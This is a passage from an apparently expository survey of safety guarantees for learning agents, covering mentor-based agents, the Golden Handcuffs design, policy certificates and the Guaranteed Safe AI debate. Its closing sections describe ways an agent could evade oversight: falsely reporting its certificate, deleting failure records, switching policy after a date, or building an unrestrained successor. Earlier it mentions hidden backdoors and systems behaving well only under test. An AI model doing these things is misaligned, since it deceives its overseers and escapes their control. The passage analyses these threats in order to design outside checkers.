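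The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It compares the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same state and then act separately, so an agent that ends up in Hell can fall short of the mentor even if it does as well as possible there. If the total added risk is at most $R$ for every way of defining the risk that satisfies local generalisation, the agent's reward over $T$ steps falls at most $(T+1)R$ below the mentor's. With rewards between 0 and 1, an added risk of 1 percent reduces the agent's reward by at most about 1 percent of the largest possible total.

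The main practical problem is the number of questions, which grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of decisions and $n$ is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, an agent making a million decisions would ask about 32,000 questions with one feature and about 530,000 with ten. With ten features, it would still be asking at one step in ten after $10^{22}$ decisions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and recognising unfamiliar situations reliably is still an open problem.

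An agent that relies on a mentor rather than a certificate learns that it isn't much worse than the mentor, but not how far it is from the best policy. If the mentor is a cautious doctor who never uses drug C, the agent won't use it either.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen use the agent's forecast to decide when a mentor takes over. Their agent keeps a probability for every environment a computer program could simulate and plans for the highest expected reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward could be as low as $-L$. After a long period of good rewards, it expects more of them as long as it stays with what it knows, but it can't rule out $-L$ in a new kind of situation.

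The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to $-1$ or below. If it assigns probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ from now on, its expected value is at most $1-(L+1)p$. For $L = 1{,}000$, the mentor takes over once $p$ reaches about 0.2 percent. The Golden Handcuffs agent gives anything unfamiliar a lower value so that it will leave the decision to the mentor, whereas ORLC is optimistic and gives an untried drug a high value so that it will try it.

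The safety result covers any event $E$ that a program can recognise. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest such program. If

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the agent's own planning never triggers $E$ before a mentor has done so. A user doesn't have to list the disasters in advance, because the result holds for every event that is simple enough. But if a mentor causes $E$, the event is no longer new, and the protection weakens each time it happens again.

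The price lies in the size of $L$. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text, and protection against an event of that complexity needs an $L$ of at least $10^{30}$. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps at which the low forecast hands over control is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac1w$$

where $w$ is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true environment. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w = 2^{-100}$, this is about 7 million steps for $L = 1{,}000$ and $10^{34}$ for $L = 2^{100}$. The true number may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't promise that an agent with strong protection will ever act much on its own.

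Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. At step $t$, a takeover begins with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lasts for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. These takeovers let the agent eventually do about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, but this takes a long time. At step one million, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a mentor takes over about once every 100 steps under the agent's control and stays for 230, so mentors are still in control about 70 percent of the time.

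Both results assume that the true environment is among those the agent considers. The safety result is useful only if the mentors never cause the disaster, even when they take over in a situation that another policy created. The agent isn't computable, so any real version must approximate it. The agent will also avoid an excellent outcome that requires something no mentor can do, because it treats good surprises like bad ones.

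### Rare catastrophes in an average

Unlike the guarantees for the rover and the mentored agent, a policy certificate doesn't limit the chance that something terrible ever happens, because it concerns only the expected return. If 100 patients in a million die and each death loses 8 points of return, the average return falls by only 0.0008 points, or 0.01 percent, which is far below any practical tolerance.

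Tightening the certificate is impractical. At ORLC's rate, certifying a policy to within 0.0008 points would take more than two billion patients in the clinic, even ignoring constant factors. Averaging over only the worst tenth of outcomes, as conditional value at risk does, increases the effect tenfold to 0.008 points, which is still too small to notice.

Counting deaths directly takes far fewer patients than the certificate does, because ordinary variation in symptoms doesn't enter the count. If a policy has a death rate of 1 in 10,000 or more, the chance of seeing no deaths among $n$ patients is at most $0.9999^n$, which falls below 5 percent at about 30,000 patients. A clinic that treats that many patients with one fixed policy and sees no deaths can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the death rate is below 1 in 10,000. The test is still dangerous for an unknown treatment, since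 a rate of 1 in 10,000 would lead to three deaths on average during the trial.

An agent can also include harm in its objective. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts $\beta$ times a policy's harm rate from its expected reward and proves a bound on the learned policy's excess harm. That bound shrinks almost as fast as the regret if the best action is usually much better than the others. The protection depends on $\beta$, so somebody has to decide explicitly how many points of ordinary benefit one injury is worth. For a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 to lower the combined score by 0.1 points, $\beta$ has to be 1,000.

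### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about harm itself, for AI systems far more general than a treatment policy. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that people can check.

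A policy certificate has the same three parts on a small scale. The world model is the set of Markov decision processes that fit the agent's data, the specification is a minimum return, and the verifier is the backward recursion. But Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to cover every future effect that matters for safety. A model with five health states and a symptom score doesn't cover those effects for a patient, let alone for a system that writes software or runs a laboratory.

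Dalrymple and colleagues base their case on the limits of testing. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. A developer can also hide a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without the trigger, and a system that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

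They accept that testing can give simple numerical bounds, but their own example shows that these bounds are weak. They conclude that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that fails exactly once per million miles would pass this test 37 percent of the time, so at 95 percent confidence the data support only a limit of three failures per million miles. Even that limit holds only while other drivers behave as they did during the test.

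Critics doubt that a proof would be much better. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather work out directly what could go wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's authors, calls the talk one of the two most substantive critiques.

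The original paper responds to this objection by arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A verifier can also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For an error probability of 0.1 percent per step and 500 steps, this bound is 61 percent. The formula quantifies the uncertainty, but it also supports the critics, since a proof about a long task guarantees little unless the model is extremely accurate.

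Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because it suggests that the system could have such a model, but a guarantee requires one that people can inspect and trust. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes to address this with agents that learn both a predictive model and a simpler symbolic one that a verifier can analyse. It cites early results in which researchers measured the error between the two models, but the combined system is still a research plan.

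The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries discussed at a conference, lists guaranteed safety as a research priority. It also states that current methods can't give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, finds no approach that is sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and still useful. For instance, when a program translates a safety rule from English into logic, the result is usually well formed but often differs in meaning from the original, so a verifier may prove the wrong statement. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

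*AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives a more hopeful view of verifying the software around the agent. Formal verification used to take so much expert labour that few engineers attempted it, but AI coding agents could now make it practical at scale. Proving that a container is inescapable, or that a program never reveals a password, requires a model of only the software and hardware, not of human society. Easier proofs help much less when the hard part is defining harm.

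*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that some limits on proving that an AI system complies with a policy are fundamental, not just practical. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for gatekeeping AI agents. Failing to certify *every* safe program matters less than it sounds, because a gate that rejects many safe programs can still keep out every dangerous one, and a developer needs a proof for only one program, which they can design to be easy to verify. However, such a gate would also keep out useful systems that are safe but that nobody can prove safe.

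### Who should compute the number

So far the agent has calculated its own certificate. This is reasonable for a simple algorithm like ORLC, but less reasonable for an agent that training has rewarded for getting permission to act. If such an agent is allowed to act whenever its certificate is below one point, it could easily get permission by reporting 0.9, whether or not that bound is valid.

For a tabular agent, a separate program can calculate the certificate. In the clinic, computing both the upper and lower values takes about 1,500 multiplications per patient, so the program can recompute the policy and its certificate from the raw records without relying on the agent's report. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about proofs. Finding a proof may take a powerful AI system that nobody understands, but a few hundred lines of code can check it, and people need to trust only those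 lines.

The checker also needs records that the agent can't edit. Suppose a drug cures half of all patients, and the agent deletes half of the failures. The remaining records show a cure rate of 67 percent, so a certificate based on them would be false even if the calculation is correct. Poor exploration is less of a threat, because it keeps the optimality certificate large.

The policy that runs must also be the one the checker evaluated. This is easy to ensure for a table that assigns a drug to each state, because the checker can look up the drug itself and the agent never has to act. A neural network may respond to information that the model leaves out. If it can read the date, it could follow the certified policy until January and then switch to a different one, and no record from before January would show the difference. The checker therefore has to control what the network receives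 as well as what it does.

In the Golden Handcuffs design, the warning comes from the agent's own forecast. The agent plans as if no mentor would ever take over. Ebtekar and Cohen expect this internal trigger to be more robust than a shutdown button, which an agent might learn to anticipate. They don't rule out that the agent could build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then takes control of the original may be unable to stop the successor. An outside checker has the same weakness, because it can block only the actions that pass through it.
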